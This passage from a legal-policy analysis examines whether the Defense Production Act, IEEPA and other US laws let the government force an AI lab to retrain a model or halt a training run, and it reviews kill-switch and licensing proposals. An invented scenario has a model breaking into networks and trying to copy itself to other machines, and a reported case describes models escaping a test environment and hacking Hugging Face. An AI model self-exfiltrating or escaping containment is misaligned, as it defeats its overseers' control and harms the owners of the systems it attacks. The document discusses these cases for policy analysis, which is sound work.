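The government could argue that it is ordering the same product on different terms. Dropping the contract terms would not change the model's weights, which supports that argument, although Claude would still refuse some requests because of its training. Commerce Department regulations let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale", but the department can override the refusal. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which has broad language about conditions.

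Anthropic would probably have answered that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation language arguably favors the government, but he agrees with Charlie Bullock of LawAI that neither side has a "slam dunk".

### A retrained model

The harsher demand would be for Anthropic to train the refusals out of Claude. A Claude without refusals looks much more like a new product, and the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies have claimed that the DPA lets them order products a company does not normally make. Baker replies that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and did not. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology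 item.

Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which expressly allows compulsion, while the law it used against Apple only fills gaps in court procedure. But a lab could argue that training a model involves editorial choices and that forced retraining would make the lab express values it rejects, a question courts have not settled.

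Even a valid order might not produce a good model. The order would bind the company, but the company's researchers could resign, and officials would struggle to tell whether slow progress was deliberate or due to a difficult technical problem.

Because of the criminal penalties, a lab would probably comply under protest and seek a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. It might also give in before the government issued any order. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth needed only a credible threat, and the legal uncertainty helped make it credible.

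### Whether allocation could deny a lab its computing power

The closest precedent is a 1944 Supreme Court decision about heating oil. L. P. Steuart & Bro., a Washington dealer, broke the rationing rules during World War II, and the government barred it from receiving fuel oil for a year. The statute then in force gave the president power to allocate scarce materials, in almost the same words the DPA uses now. The Court upheld the order because a dealer that ignores rationing wastes a scarce supply. It added that the case would be quite different if the government had cut off the dealer for reasons unrelated to distributing oil efficiently.

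Officials could therefore defend an order taking a lab's computing power to meet an urgent military need. They would have much more trouble defending an order to leave the chips idle because the lab's model was dangerous, since that would not make any goods available for defense. Mehra, who reads the DPA narrowly, argues that the law's purpose is to ensure that critical goods are available for that use.

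The Commerce Department's regulations allow an allocation directive that prohibits the use of particular facilities or diverts them to another purpose, which seems to include stopping a training run. But the regulations reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the economy. They also call for spreading the burden fairly among suppliers, so an order against a single lab would fit poorly with that policy.

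The Pentagon could also act less directly by placing a very large priority order with the lab's cloud provider. The provider would have to fill that order first and might have no chips left for the lab. This would work only if the lab rents its computers and the Pentagon can pay. The stopgap funding law in force in the fall of 2026 barred the Pentagon from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026).

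### Renewal until December 11, 2026

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps extending it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap law that extended it again, to December 11. The amendment appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

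*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the procedure for a package combining another stopgap spending bill with the annual defense policy bill, but that the package's terms were still unsettled. Congress passed one of its last two DPA extensions in a stopgap and the other in a defense policy bill, so the package would be a natural place for the next one.

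If the Defense Production Act lapsed, agencies facing a crisis could not issue new priority contracts, although they could arguably still place orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Until Congress acted, they could not place priority orders with a lab that had no such contract.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7688* (2026) would let the president control a material's general distribution in the civilian market for only a year, plus one extension of up to 180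 days. These limits would not stop a president willing to declare an emergency over AI.

### Foreign investors as a route to IEEPA

IEEPA applies only to property in which a foreign party has an interest, but that property can belong to an American organization. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury froze the assets of several American Muslim charities that it accused of supporting terrorism. One of them, the Global Relief Foundation, argued that its property was American because it was an Illinois corporation. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2002, holding that the statute covers property from which a foreigner benefits, even if the legal owner is American.

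A president could try to apply this reasoning to a lab with foreign shareholders. Sovereign funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank has invested heavily in OpenAI. The lab would reply that shareholders do not own a company's assets, as the Supreme Court explained in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003). When the Treasury blocks an investor that holds less than half of a company, it normally freezes only that investor's shares, which also supports the lab's position. The president would have a better argument if a foreign bank had lent money against the lab's chips, because a lender has an interest in the property used as collateral.

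The president would also have to identify a threat that came substantially from abroad. Officials could say that foreign spies might steal the weights. That is plausible, but it is a better reason to order stronger security than to stop the training.

### The charity rulings on warrants and notice

In February 2006, the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated whether to put the group on its blacklist. In 2009 a federal judge in Ohio ruled that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment and required a warrant based on probable cause. The judge also found that the Treasury had violated due process by failing to give KindHearts the reasons for the freeze and a meaningful chance to answer them.

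The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in 2011 in a case about the Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi charity. It found enough evidence to support the blacklisting, but held that the Treasury should have explained its reasons and obtained a warrant to freeze the assets. The decision binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., however, had ruled in 2002 that freezing a charity's assets was not a seizure.

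A warrant requirement need not cause much delay, since a judge can sign a warrant the same day without alerting the target. Probable cause is the harder problem. The Treasury suspected the charities of financing terrorists, but if a lab is training a model lawfully, it is unclear what officials would claim to have probable cause to believe.

The rulings came too late to help the charities much. KindHearts waited three and a half years for its decision, and Al Haramain more than seven. A lab would have better lawyers and could ask for an emergency injunction, but it would lose more with each week of delay.

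### What the tariff ruling changes

In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the government based its tariffs on the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA. The Supreme Court held that these words do not grant a power to tax. A president who ordered a lab to stop training would have stronger support in the text, because IEEPA lets the president "prohibit" the "use" of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

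Chief Justice John Roberts also argued that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century of existence, which made such a sweeping claim of power suspect. A lab could make the same argument against an order to stop research inside the United States. But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case, and three justices dissented. There is therefore no majority for requiring especially clear wording in an emergency law.

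The timing of the case is less encouraging for a lab. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled on February 20, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), about a year after Trump imposed the first of them. An unlawful order to stop a training run could therefore stay in force for longer than the run would have taken.

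### Seizure without a statute

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main limit on a president who acts without statutory authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 on June 2, less than eight weeks later.

Two laws, including the original DPA, then allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not met the conditions of either. His lawyers called the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress later let the DPA's seizure power expire, so a president who took over a lab today would probably start from that weak position. Congress has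 kept a few narrower powers, including one to take over a plant that refuses military orders during war or when war is imminent.

### Invention secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defense agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. It blocks publication but not research. A lab can avoid an order by not applying for a patent, and many labs prefer to keep their training methods as trade secrets.

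### An invented example: a training run inside a closed lab

Suppose a lab in Colorado has 200 researchers, 60 of whom are foreign nationals without permanent residence. It has never released a model and has no customers. It owns its data center, and a Gulf sovereign fund holds 4% of its shares. Its current training run has six weeks left. An employee tells the government that early versions of the model can break into well-defended networks and have tried to copy themselves to other machines. The lab says it has the problem under control and refuses to stop.

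| Tool | What it would stop | How soon | What officials must find | Risk of losing in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export letter | Foreign staff's access to the weights and training methods | The same day | For example, an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in a listed country | Moderate |
| DPA demand for information | Nothing, but officials could learn about the run | Days or weeks | They need the information to administer the act or study the industry | Moderate |
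| DPA priority order | Training on computers that the order ties up | Days or weeks | The order promotes national defense | Low for real defense work, high for a pretext |
| DPA allocation order | The run, if the order takes the data center | Days | Priority orders cannot meet defense needs | High |
| IEEPA freeze | Payments and supplies, and soon the run | Hours after an emergency declaration | A foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property | High |
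| Invention secrecy order | Disclosure of a patented method | Only after the lab applies for a patent | Disclosure would harm national security | Low |
| Seizure without a statute | Everything | Hours | No statute sets a test | Very high |

Officials would probably start with the deemed-export letter, because it is fast and export law fits weights better than it fits remote use of a model. The letter would bar the 60 foreign researchers, but the other 140 could continue the run. Those barred might include the people studying the model's attempts to copy itself. A long ban would also make it very hard for American labs to recruit abroad, as Rozenshtein warned about the June 2026 order.

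The letter's second weakness is that the military-intelligence rule requires a risk involving countries such as China or Russia, but officials fear what the model might do in Colorado. Giving their real reason would weaken their legal case.

The government could at least learn more by using the DPA's information power, which covers records, premises and property. Biden relied on this power for his reporting order, which Mehra considers unlawful because it had little to do with producing or securing goods for defense. A one-time inspection of a single lab might be easier to justify, but the lab could go to court before letting inspectors in, and the training run might finish before they got access.

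An IEEPA freeze would be the most effective way to stop the run, because banks would block the lab's payments and its electricity supplier might cut off its power rather than risk prosecution. But its legal basis would be a 4% shareholder with no apparent role in the danger. A judge in Colorado would not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's ruling on warrants, though the lab would certainly cite it.

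Officials might best justify taking the lab's computers by finding an urgent use for them. They could allocate the data center to finding and fixing weaknesses in the networks that the model could attack, which would also halt the run. The lab would argue that this was a pretext, and it would have a strong case if the government had plenty of other computers.

If the model had broken into someone else's system, a judge could issue a criminal warrant to seize the servers as evidence. Without such a break-in, none of these statutes clearly lets officials stop a domestic training run because the model is dangerous. The government has a narrow power over the lab's foreign staff that it can use quickly. To do more, it would have to stretch laws that Congress wrote for defense supplies and foreign threats.

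### Proposals for a power to block a model

Some labs have asked for a clearer power. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Amodei wanted that power to come with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, would have an evaluator test models but not let it block them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

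Members of Congress have proposed several versions of federal oversight for frontier AI. An early bill would have had the Energy Department oversee models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of total computing work. It covered dangers such as loss of control and attacks on infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

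The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would cover both the development and deployment of frontier models. It combines safety reports, independent audits and incident reporting with an emergency authority, and would override some state laws. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", but with "a big stick attached".

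Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down their models, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* from Lieu's office. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations, according to the office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

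The Kill Switch Act would generally apply only to companies earning at least $500 million a year from their models, so it would not cover the Colorado lab, which has nothing on sale. Anthropic's plan concerns deployment, and the lab has deployed nothing. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require reports from any developer that trains a model past 10^26 operations, so the government would be more likely to learn about the run without a whistleblower.

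### Objections to a licensing power

A licensing law would face constitutional challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines risks under the First Amendment and administrative law, and argues that due process requires the government to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. That definition would determine when officials owe the developer a hearing. A power to stop training might raise fewer speech problems than a power to stop publication, since the public has not yet received any output from an unfinished model.

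In practice, a fixed computing threshold can also miss a dangerous model trained efficiently and burden a harmless one. In its review of OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that policymakers would still have to create most of what such a system needs, including threshold definitions and institutions to assess models. Without these, officials would have the power to block a model without an agreed way to judge it.

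Many people also fear that an administration would use the power against companies it disliked. Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes this a serious concern, but it is also a reason to pass a statute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says that Trump already runs the equivalent of a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress and "in near-total secrecy". According to the Institute for Law & AI, administration officials had considered requiring approval before a model's release, similar to the system for new drugs. A public law could at least set a standard and let a lab appeal to someone outside the agency.

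A power to pause training for a limited time would be easier to defend than a power to stop it indefinitely. Labs regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume a paused run from the latest copy. A mistaken ten-day pause would leave the lab's computers idle and might shrink its lead over a rival, but it would not destroy the model. Congress could let officials order such a pause immediately, based on written findings, and require a judge's approval to extend it.
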